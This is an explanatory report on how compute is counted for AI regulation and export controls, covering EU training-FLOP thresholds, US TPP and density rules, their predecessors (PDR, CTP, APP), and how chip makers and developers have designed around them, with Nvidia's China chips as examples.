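# Counting conventions for AI compute thresholds and how they get gamed

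## What does it mean to count compute, and what is gaming the count?

Compute is the calculation that AI chips do, or their capacity to do it. A compute threshold is the amount of compute at which a law or export rule begins to impose a duty, a licence requirement or a ban on people who build or run AI. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Under a US export rule in force since 19 November 2026, a company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide more than a set computing capacity to firms headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

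Neither number means much without a counting convention, which sets which operations count, whether a rough calculation counts as much as an exact one, which machines' operations are added together, and over what period. These choices also decide who needs a licence, so anyone who wants a low count has a reason to study them.

### Speed and work

The US rule limits hardware capacity, which is how much computation the chips could do per second, whether or not they are used. The EU threshold applies to the total computation done in a training run, however long the run takes. A law-journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, the chip's performance is the car's speed.

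The unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The unit of speed is FLOP/s, operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, take as their example the A100, an older AI chip from the US company Nvidia, which can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A week at that pace comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. (The notation trips people up, because manufacturers write "FLOPS" for the speed and many other people write "FLOPs" for the amount.)

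"16-bit" refers to precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Fewer bits make a calculation faster but coarser. For the H100, the chip in the worked example below, Nvidia lists peak speeds of 67 trillion operations a second at 64 bits, 1,979 trillion at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. A chip reaches its peak speed only if all its arithmetic units work all the time. According to a footnote in the Nvidia datasheet, the 16-bit and 8-bit figures also assume "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Without it, they fall by half. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, notes that sparsity is generally irrelevant to training and that the datasheet gives a reader no way to tell ("you just have to know!"). So the usual 16-bit figure for an H100 is 989 trillion, and 1,979 trillion is right only for 8-bit work. These figures are for the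 version that mounts on a server board. The plug-in card version has a peak of about 757 trillion at 16 bits.

Real jobs run well below a chip's peak speed. The share of the peak they achieve is called utilisation, and Clark assumes 40% for a well-tuned H100 run, citing Google's figure of about 46% for its PaLM model. Much of the shortfall comes from waiting for data. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads and writes its own memory, 3.35 trillion bytes a second on an H100. The chip's peak is 989 trillion operations a second, so it has to perform about 295 operations for every byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. On an H100 it is 900 billion bytes a second, roughly a quarter of the memory rate, and a large training run needs constant exchange because no single chip can do the job.

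### One cluster, several counts

The formula for training compute in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) has four terms:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation. Take 1,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation:

1,000 × 8,640,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP

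The US measure is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. It doesn't depend on how long the chip runs or how much of its capacity is used. One H100 has 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP, and a thousand have about 15.8 million.

Some proposals for international agreements would use plain FLOP/s instead. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, of which four specify thresholds. Two of the four, by Miotti and by Aguirre, would put both training runs and hardware under licensing or monitoring above certain lines. Here is the same cluster against each kind of line:

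| Rule or proposal | What it counts | The 1,000 H100s | Line | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Below |
| US remote-access rule | Capacity for the restricted customers | 15.8 million TPP | 12 million TPP | Above, if they get all of it |
| Miotti's proposal | Speed | 9.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s | Above |
| Aguirre's proposal | Speed | 9.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s | Just below |

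The last row uses 16-bit operations. Count 8-bit operations and the cluster is at nearly twice Aguirre's line, with no change to the hardware.

The owner can also change the amount of work without changing the speed, or the speed without changing the work. If the 1,000 chips stay on the same job, the run crosses the EU line after about 293 days, while the TPP stays the same. If the owner uses 500 chips for 200 days, the training compute is the same as before, but the TPP halves to 7.9 million, which is under the US line. A cap on capacity can therefore slow a developer who is willing to wait, but it can't stop them. A threshold on work can catch that developer, but only if someone knows what the chips were doing the whole time.

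### Why regulators count compute

Before a model is built, regulators want to know what it will be able to do and how much harm could follow. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they use compute as a proxy. Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for this, and their argument rests first on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater potential for misuse or accident. Each of these relationships is only approximate. But a developer can estimate a run's compute before starting it and calculate it easily afterwards, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets.

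Compute costs money, so a threshold also separates developers by budget. Assuming 8-bit training and a price of $2 an hour for an H100, Clark estimated that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, before adding 50% for bugs and failed runs. (At that price, the 100-day example costs $4.8 million.) Startups and university groups mostly fall below such a threshold without needing an exemption. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes, from the regulator's perspective, that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs and that each does so once or twice a year.

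Sara Hooker, the main critic, argued in 2024 that nobody can say with confidence how risk varies with compute, that the relationship is changing fast, and that fixed thresholds will therefore probably fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) builds on her objection, adding that developers can reuse existing models or shift compute from training to answering questions. Heim and Koessler think Hooker's critique lacks nuance, but they concede much of it. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for risk, and they want regulators to use it only as a first filter, with tests of the model itself determining what safeguards it needs.

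That defence works well for a reporting duty, where a wrongly caught developer loses some time on paperwork. It is weaker for export controls, where the number can decide whether a sale happens. The case for counting there is more indirect. Chips are a necessary input, customs officers can find them, and a country with fewer chips can train and run fewer large models. The stakes for each sale are also higher, so a low count brings a greater reward.

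### Gaming, violation and efficiency

Gaming means lawfully lowering the counted number while keeping most of what the rule was meant to limit. Breaking the rule, as smugglers do, is a violation. In December 2025 the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China, according to Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. Gaming and violations can occur in the same market. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) described two Chinese routes to Nvidia compute, renting it abroad and buying cards that comply with the export limits, which are both gaming as long as the parties follow the rules. It also described a black market, which violates them, where a rack of the newer B300 chips cost $2.8 million.

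What counts as gaming changes when the rules change. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued the remote-access rule to close the rental route. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. A rental that was gaming at the start of November 2026 could need a licence by the end of the month. The legal status of the older rentals is also disputed. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls BIS's assertions about their legality contestable.

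Ordinary efficiency gains are harder to separate from gaming, because they also lower the count while preserving the capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. At that pace, a result that once took 10^25 FLOP takes a sixteenth as much three years later. Heim and Koessler do not regard this as circumvention, since techniques would gradually improve without any threshold. A reasonable test is whether the developer would have made the same choice without the threshold. Often the answer is unclear, because a smaller model is cheaper to run and also easier to keep below a threshold. Still, the remedies differ. If efficiency gains have eroded a threshold, the regulator can move it. If developers are gaming the threshold, they may just game the new one too, so the counting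 convention itself needs to be revised.

### Why the measure weakens, and five ways to lower it

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary indicators as targets and seen their relationship with inflation break down; *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the popular phrasing to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. A proxy tracks the goal only under the conditions in which the two were first compared, and people who aim at the proxy change those conditions. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome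 depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal takes extreme values. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal and still found a case of over-optimisation when extreme gaps are common. For compute, the gap is the capability that the count misses. The count can remain useful even when developers try hard to lower it, provided that nearly every way of doing so also lowers capability. But if a few designs cut the count enormously and capability hardly at all, engineers who search for a low count will tend to find them.

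Their methods fall into five groups.

An engineer working under a compute limit gains the most by improving what the limit does not measure. TPP is calculated from peak speed and bit length, so a designer at the limit can still add memory bandwidth, which reduces the time the chip spends waiting. Training thresholds have a similar gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing threshold regimes and finds that none imposes a duty based on inference compute, which a model uses when it answers. According to the paper, a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might require only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference with longer reasoning and repeated attempts.

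Designing a system to stay just below the line takes less ingenuity. At 15,824 TPP each, 758 H100s come to 11.99 million, and an operator with a restricted customer in mind could stop buying there. Chip makers do the equivalent when they design individual chips to fall just below a limit, which produces what Downing calls "compliant cards".

Splitting divides one large thing into several small ones. For example, two sites with 500 H100s each have 7.9 million TPP apiece. BIS anticipated this and adds together "linked data centers" that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster therefore advises operators with several sites to assess whether the rule would combine them and whether to separate the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice and may produce a real separation, but it also shows how quickly operators can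 start designing their sites around an aggregation rule.

Relabelling moves compute into a category that the count leaves out. Developers often train on synthetic data, meaning text or other material that a model has generated. The European Commission (2025) wants them to count the compute used to generate this data, including for samples they discard, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, all 100 count. But developers need not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible. A developer near the threshold could publish its synthetic data and subtract the compute used to generate it, though the model would learn the same things from the data.

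A developer can lower its reported compute by choosing the most favourable counting convention, without changing the chips, the data or the model. The Commission lets developers estimate training compute by any method, as long as they judge, to the best of their ability, that the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A run that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore be reported as 9.5 × 10^24, which is within the margin and below the threshold. A developer who knew the higher figure and reported the lower one would be in violation, because the lower figure would not be its best judgement. It would be much harder to fault a developer who had two defensible methods and chose the one that gave the lower estimate.

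## How did export rules count computers before AI, and why was each measure replaced?

The US government restricted exports of fast computers for decades before large AI models existed, largely because weapons laboratories used such machines to design nuclear warheads and simulate tests. Officials wanted a single number that exporters could use to determine whether a machine needed a licence, and by 2006 they had adopted their third formula for calculating it.

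### Processing data rate

The processing data rate (PDR), in use during the 1980s, was roughly the number of bits a processor could handle in a second. For whole-number arithmetic the formula was:

PDR = (0.85a + 0.15m + 0.55n) / (0.85Ta + 0.15Tm)

Here a and m are the lengths in bits of an addition instruction and a multiplication instruction, n is the length in bits of the numbers, and Ta and Tm are the times the two operations take. A similar formula covered floating-point arithmetic, and the higher of the two results counted. Each additional processor that shared the same memory added 75% of its own rate.

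A machine with 32-bit instructions and 32-bit numbers might add in 0.1 microseconds and multiply in 0.5. Its rate would be 49.6 bits divided by 0.16 microseconds, or 310 million bits a second. Tech Monitor reported a relaxation that raised the limit for China from 285 million to 550 million bits a second, which would have brought this machine under the limit. The limit for the Eastern Bloc rose only from 48 million to 78 million.

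The formula suited a processor that finished one instruction before it started the next. Lawrence (1989), in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, reviewed designs that it no longer fitted, including machines with attached coprocessors and machines that overlapped successive instructions, and found it hard to apply the definition consistently. The National Bureau of Standards had already looked into replacing the floating-point formula with performance measured on benchmark programs, but the Commerce Department chose another theoretical formula.

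### Composite theoretical performance

From August 1991 the department rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The exporter first worked out how fast each computing element in the machine could run, counting whole-number and logic operations as well as floating-point ones. The second step was to multiply that rate by a factor for word length, the older name for precision:

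L = 1/3 + (word length / 96)

A 64-bit operation therefore counted as 1, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as a half. (Today's TPP has a steeper scale, on which a 16-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 64-bit one.)

The last step was to add the elements together at a discount. Elements after the first counted at 75% if they shared memory. Otherwise, the rate started at 75% and fell in stages to 30% beyond the 256th element, with a further cut for most elements whose data links ran below 20 million bytes a second. Without shared memory, a hundred equal processors counted as about 60 on fast links, or about 22 if each was rated above 50 MTOPS and the links ran at 5 million bytes a second. CTP therefore partly accounted for interconnect bandwidth, but only up to a speed that soon became ordinary.

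Gordon Bell, chief scientist at the computer maker Stardent, attacked the CTP formula in *If you like pointless exercises* in May 1991, three months before it took effect. He had a commercial interest in the outcome, but his main objection was technical. He argued that no machine could ever reach the speed CTP implied, because the figure mixed different kinds of operation with arbitrary constants and had no physical meaning. PDR had at least come close to the peak speed manufacturers advertised, and an engineer could check it by experiment. Bell also complained that a machine doing quick logic operations on 16-bit data could get the same rating as one doing 64-bit arithmetic. He wanted the department to base its limits on established benchmarks, chosen to suit the use it was trying to prevent.

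### From 195 to 190,000

The formula lasted 15 years, but the threshold kept moving. The main steps were these:

| Date | Line, in MTOPS | Reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| September 1993 | 2,000 announced; 1,500 adopted in February 1994 | Workstations had reached the old line |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Forecast that 7,000-MTOPS machines would be widely available within two years |
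| August 2000 | 28,000 | Eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS expected early in 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Faster mass-market machines and foreign supply |
| January 2002 | 190,000, in force from March | A popular 32-processor server |

The first two rows are definitions of a supercomputer, while the later ones are licensing limits for "Tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included Russia, China, India and Israel. The rows aren't directly comparable, but the threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, or about one doubling a year.

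In 1993 the Clinton administration announced a supercomputer threshold of 2,000 (HPC Select News, *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*, 1993), but the rule that the Bureau of Export Administration (1994) issued five months later set it at 1,500. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, explain that Japan, the other main supplier, had protested against the US decision and would go no higher than 1,500. The 190,000 figure has two dates because it applied to two separate limits. In 2002 it became the upper limit for using a licence exception for Tier 3. The control list threshold stayed at 28,000 until December 2003, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

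Manufacturers pressed for these increases. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, describes how the electronics industry lobbied vigorously before the 1993 decision, when workstation makers found that their products now counted as supercomputers. This lobbying sought to change the threshold, not the count, so it wasn't gaming. Advances in ordinary computers supported the companies' case. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, many of them above the 1996 civilian limit.

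The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) describes the principle as setting the limit just above what a worrying buyer could already get from non-US sources. That makes sense if a stricter limit would lose US firms sales without stopping anyone. But it means the limit rises as faster machines become common, even though they remain just as useful for weapons work. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a 958-MTOPS Cray. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, counted 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them between 20,000 and 28,000. The president's report justifying the increase to 28,000 mentioned only 22 applications and didn't assess what any of them would mean for US security.

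### Clusters, upgrades and smuggling

GAO's larger finding was that the controls would be ineffective at any threshold because they applied to single machines. A machine above 28,000 MTOPS needed a licence, but people had already linked ordinary computers, none of which needed one, into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS.

Specialists had foreseen this. In *High-Performance Computing*, Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) pointed out that manufacturers were making microprocessors in runs of 100,000 or more, and that a suitcase could hold tens or hundreds of them. But they warned that the hardware of one commercial parallel machine was "all but useless" without the right system software. By 2000 that software was widely available, some of it free on the internet. Linking computers added only 10 to 30% to their cost, according to a Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory analysis cited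 by GAO, and clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines.

That last figure is a reason not to treat a 70,000-MTOPS cluster as equal to a supercomputer with the same rating. Los Alamos officials told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Some problems cannot be divided among separate machines, and for those a limit on single computers could still work. Defense Department officials still wanted to deny such countries specialised machines, and industry experts estimated that around 300 of these were sold a year.

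Most clustering was not gaming by the previous section's test, because most users would have built clusters even without the threshold. Clusters spread because they were cheap. Clemson University in South Carolina had one, though no export rule prevented it from buying a supercomputer. But a buyer in a restricted country could also use clusters to stay under the licence threshold, and a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that Chinese users were linking lower-end machines to increase their power. It is unclear from the report whether they did this to avoid licensing or to save money, but the effect on the control was the same.

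Upgrades were a more obvious way to game the rule, which applied to a computer as the exporter shipped it. A machine with four processor slots and one processor could probably be exported without a licence, and the customer could then buy three more uncontrolled processors to fill the empty slots. GAO recorded a proposal to rate machines by the highest performance the customer could reach, though this would not have addressed clusters.

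Some sales also violated the licence requirement, which a better formula would not have prevented. Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers this way and installed them at Sarov, a nuclear weapons centre. A Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems machine to a Chinese military research institute without a licence.

### The 2006 rule

In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. It was carrying out an agreement by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civil and military uses. The new formula was much shorter:

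APP = W1 × R1 + W2 × R2 + … + Wn × Rn

R is a processor's peak rate of floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a list of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor.

The restriction to 64 bits corrected a distortion in CTP. Makers of cheap processors had added instructions for sound and video that handle several short numbers at once. Suppose a chip can do either one 64-bit operation or four 16-bit operations in a cycle. Under CTP, each 16-bit operation counted as half, for a total of two, and the exporter had to use the higher figure. This doubled the chip's rating although it was no better at scientific calculation. The bureau put the overstatement at up to a factor of two. The distortion came from technical progress and can't have been gaming, because a designer who wanted a low CTP would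 have left out instructions that raised it.

Counting only 64-bit arithmetic removed the distortion and suited the weapons calculations the bureau had in mind. It also gave a rating of zero to any processor with no 64-bit arithmetic, however fast it was at shorter word lengths.

The weights adjusted for the gap between peak speed and useful speed. Vector supercomputers came much closer to their peak than large collections of ordinary processors did on the programs that concerned the government, but CTP had treated the two much alike. The bureau chose 0.9 for vector processors after looking at applications and at results on Linpack, a standard benchmark, and described 0.3 as a rough approximation of how other machines performed by comparison. In effect, the weights are fixed utilisation figures assigned by processor type, so nobody has to measure a particular machine.

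A sharp division by processor type can itself be gamed. To count as a vector processor, a chip needed at least two vector units and at least eight vector registers (small stores for lists of numbers) that each held at least 64 elements. A chip with 63-element registers would have counted at a third of the vector processor's rate.

The bureau set the line at 0.75 WT. It considered what the Defense and Energy Departments bought and used, which technology the government could realistically control, and what Tier 3 countries could already achieve, including Chinese clusters on the public list of the 500 fastest computers. The change loosened the controls, because every machine at or below 190,000 MTOPS and some faster ones fell below 0.75 WT. The bureau expected licence applications for such computers to fall by six, or about 90%, over six months.

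Since 1999 people had suggested several other measures, from processor counts to formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth. GAO had faulted MTOPS for omitting factors like these, including memory retrieval times, interconnection methods and the speed of internal connections. The bureau rejected all the alternatives because they raised problems of definition or needed even more of the manufacturers' confidential data than CTP did. Memory bandwidth, for example, could be hard to define because a processor draws on several layers of memory, each with its own bandwidth, and a rule would have to choose one.

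The objection to using bandwidth was administrative, and none of this shows that bandwidth was a poor guide to performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) says an export rating should be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as a single number. Benchmarks fail the second condition, since a different operating system can change the result. Industry representatives had also told GAO that designers could get around any particular benchmark once the government adopted it. APP met all four conditions, usually with published figures alone, but it left out everything about memory.

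### Three machines with the same peak speed

The guide gives speeds for real processors, so we can compare machines with identical peaks. A processor in the NEC SX-8, a Japanese vector supercomputer, could do 16 billion 64-bit operations a second, and an AMD Opteron, an ordinary server processor, could do 5.2 billion. A machine with 104 SX-8 processors therefore has the same peak as one with 320 Opterons, 1.664 trillion operations a second.

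| Machine | Peak, trillions of operations per second | Calculation | APP | 0.75 WT line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 SX-8 processors | 1.664 | 1.664 × 0.9 | 1.50 WT | Above |
| 320 Opterons on a proprietary network | 1.664 | 1.664 × 0.3 | 0.50 WT | Below |
| 320 Opterons in 80 servers linked by Ethernet | 1.664 | 0.0208 × 0.3 | 0.006 WT | Far below |

The bureau intended the difference between the first two rows. The third row follows from an aggregation rule that did not require exporters to add together machines joined by common industry networks such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, so a whole cluster had the rating of its fastest single server. This had also been the practice under CTP, and six years after GAO's report the new formula still did not count clusters.

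The bureau left clusters without a limit more as a concession than by oversight, because the parts were on sale everywhere and it had decided to concentrate on specialised machines with proprietary designs. A university or weapons laboratory that built an Ethernet cluster after 2006 was therefore not gaming the rules.

The exemption could also lower the ratings of machines that the bureau did want to control. The guide rates the SGI Altix 4700, which had up to 10,240 processors in 20 groups. A proprietary network connected the 512 processors in each group, but InfiniBand and Ethernet connected the groups, so the full machine rated 0.98 WT, the same as one group. If SGI had cut each group to 390 processors, the full machine would have had 7,800 processors and a peak speed of about 50 trillion operations a second, but it would have rated 0.749 WT, just under the threshold.

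## How is a chip's processing power counted, and how have chips been designed to fit the limit?

The 2006 formula rated whole machines by their 64-bit arithmetic. AI developers mostly work at 16 bits or fewer, on chips that they buy by the thousand and link together, so the formula left out most of the computing power they were buying. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to control the chips themselves. It revised the test for which chips are controlled a year later, and in January 2026 it relaxed its licensing policy. Nvidia designed versions of its chips for China to stay within the limits of the first test, and designed new ones after the test changed.

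### October 2022: two tests at once

The bureau added an entry called 3A090 to the US control list. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip fell into the entry, and so needed a licence for China, only if it met two tests:

- **Processing:** its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, came to 4,800 or more.
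- **Interconnect:** it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, counting both directions and all connections except those to volatile memory.

A chip meets the processing test if it does 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

To prevent evasion, the drafters required exporters to use the highest figures the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so a company couldn't advertise one speed to customers and declare a lower one to the government. If a chip worked at several precisions, the highest product of speed and bit length counted. Speeds that relied on sparsity did not count. The bandwidth test covered any rate that a chip had or could be programmed to have, so a software limit that the buyer could remove would not have exempted a chip.

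The control covered only chips that met both the processing and the link-speed thresholds, so a designer could escape it by staying under either one, and would naturally pick whichever was easier. The A100 scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, so Nvidia could have brought it under the processing threshold by slowing it by 4%. The newer H100 scored 15,824 and would have had to lose 70% of its speed. Nvidia kept both chips' AI processing speed and cut their link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, from 600 on the A100 and 900 on the H100. It sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and the H800. A spokesperson told Reuters in November 2022 that the A800 met the government's clear test and could not be programmed to exceed it.

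Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Wafer Wars*, an article for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, that a chip with slightly lower bandwidth could perform almost identically in real AI work. They estimated that hundreds of thousands of the two chips were shipped to China. According to the US think tank IFP, the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the government blocked it.

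### Training on the H800

The best-documented test of how much the slower links hampered training came from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that trained its V3 model on H800s. In its technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek said it had used a cluster of 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours, or 57 days if every chip ran throughout. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs.

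Slow links were a particular difficulty for V3 because its design needs a lot of communication. The model consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel between chips. DeepSeek's engineers restricted each token to experts on at most four servers and scheduled the transfers to overlap with the arithmetic. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each chip, about 15%, to handle the traffic instead of the model's calculations.

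The export rule explains only part of that 15%. The links that Nvidia slowed connect the chips inside a server. Traffic between servers runs over a separate network, which was no slower for H800 owners, and developers with H100s have to work around its limits too. So the interconnect limit made DeepSeek's engineering harder and probably slowed its training somewhat, but it did not prevent a large training run. IFP counts V3 among the state-of-the-art models that DeepSeek trained on American chips it could buy legally because the restrictions came late. The controls as a whole still hurt DeepSeek, whose chief executive said that its problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

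### October 2023: TPP and performance density

A year after the first rule, officials had concluded that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) announced that it was dropping interconnect bandwidth from the test. A chip would now need a licence if it exceeded either a processing power threshold or a new density threshold, so staying below one threshold was no longer enough to avoid the requirement.

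The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also gave the processing measure its present name and formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers conventionally count this as two operations, so the formula has a factor of 2. If the chip contains several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

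The bureau rewrote the definition because commenters had pointed out that the 2022 figure could be calculated in several ways. One uncertainty was which bit length to use. AI chips often multiply 8-bit numbers and add up the results at 16 bits, and the 2022 text used the bit length of the longest input or output. Patel and colleagues noted that on one reading even the RTX 4080, a gaming graphics card, could exceed the limit, since it does 320 trillion such operations a second and 320 × 16 = 5,120. The 2023 definition uses the bit length of the longest input to the multiplication, so the same operations score 320 × 8 = 2,560.

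The second measure divides TPP by the size of the silicon:

Performance density = TPP / applicable die area

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable area is the total area, in square millimetres, of the processing dies made with non-planar transistors. These transistors stand up from the surface, and all advanced processors use them. Dies with the older flat transistors don't count, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an old factory.

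The entry has an upper level, 3A090.a, for the most powerful chips, and a lower level, 3A090.b, for chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large systems. These are the bands as the bureau published them in October 2023:

| Level | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
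| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

An exporter of a lower-level data-centre chip could notify the bureau and wait 25 days to see whether it objected, instead of filing a full licence application. Officials would presume that an application to export an upper-level chip to China should be denied.

The bureau said it added density to stop buyers from replacing restricted chips with larger numbers of small ones. Suppose Nvidia had cut the H100's 814-square-millimetre die into quarters. Each quarter would have a TPP of 3,956, which is below 4,800. But its area would also be a quarter of the original, so its density would stay at 19.4 and it would still be in 3A090.a. A tenth of the die would fall outside the limits, because its TPP would be 1,582 and no band reaches below 1,600 at any density. However, the buyer would have to package, power and connect ten chips to replace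 one.

The ceiling on operations per square millimetre also raises the cost of each unit of computing power that chip makers can freely export, because they pay for silicon by area. It caught some modest chips as well. Patel and colleagues were surprised that the rule blocked Nvidia's small but dense L4, which they considered well below anything that even China hawks wanted to restrict.

Chips that a company neither designs nor markets for data centres are exempt below 4,800 TPP, whatever their density. Nvidia's RTX 4090, another card for video games, had a TPP of about 5,280. In December 2023 the company released a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,710.

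### The H20

In October 2023 Patel and colleagues ruled out Nvidia designing another chip for China, because they thought the density limit would push Nvidia back to the level of the V100, a chip from 2017. Sixteen days later, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips, the H20, L20 and L2, and would start mass production within a month.

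The H20 was the most powerful of the three. Nvidia's published speeds and die sizes give these results:

| Chip | Speed at 16 bits, trillions per second | TPP | Die, mm² | Density | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Under the 2023 bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | 900 | Not controlled |
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 3A090.a |
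| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Not controlled |

The H20's TPP is 32 points, or 1.3%, below the 2,400 line. Because its density is above 1.6, an extra 2 trillion operations a second would have put it in 3A090.b. Its density is about 9% below the 3.2 line. The A100 is slightly above both upper lines, with a TPP 4% above 4,800 and a density 2% above 5.92.

The forecast about the V100 was half right. The H20 is close to a V100 on the two regulated measures, with about 18% more TPP and slightly higher density. Patel and colleagues had also written that Nvidia couldn't get around the density limit with blank silicon, because the regulation accounted for that. The regulation excludes dies with old transistors, but it counts the full area of a modern die even if much of the circuitry is idle. The H20 has the same large die as the H100 but 15% of its arithmetic speed. To stay below a density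 of 3.2 with that TPP, it needed a die of at least 740 square millimetres. The density limit therefore made the H20 wasteful to produce but didn't prevent Nvidia from making it.

The last number column of the table had no limit at all in 2023. The H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

### Why fast memory helps a model answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, from memory. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes in total, this takes an H100 about 21 milliseconds and an H20 about 17.5. The arithmetic for one token is roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total, which takes the H20 about half a millisecond at its 8-bit speed. The H100 does the arithmetic seven times faster, but both chips spend nearly all their time reading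 from memory. The H20 therefore writes about 57 tokens a second, 19% more than the H100's 48.

This calculation comes close to published comparisons. Patel and colleagues reported that one of the new chips was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, and IFP later put the H20's advantage at 20%.

The H20's 20% lead holds only for some workloads, because it depends on how many requests the chip is serving at once. An operator can batch requests so that reading the parameters once produces a token for each request. In the example, the H20 reaches the limit of its processing power at about 37 simultaneous requests, and the H100 at nearly 300. Past about 44 requests the H100 produces more tokens in total, and with large batches it can produce several times as many. Long conversations shift the advantage back towards the H20, because the chip must also read each conversation's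 stored context from memory.

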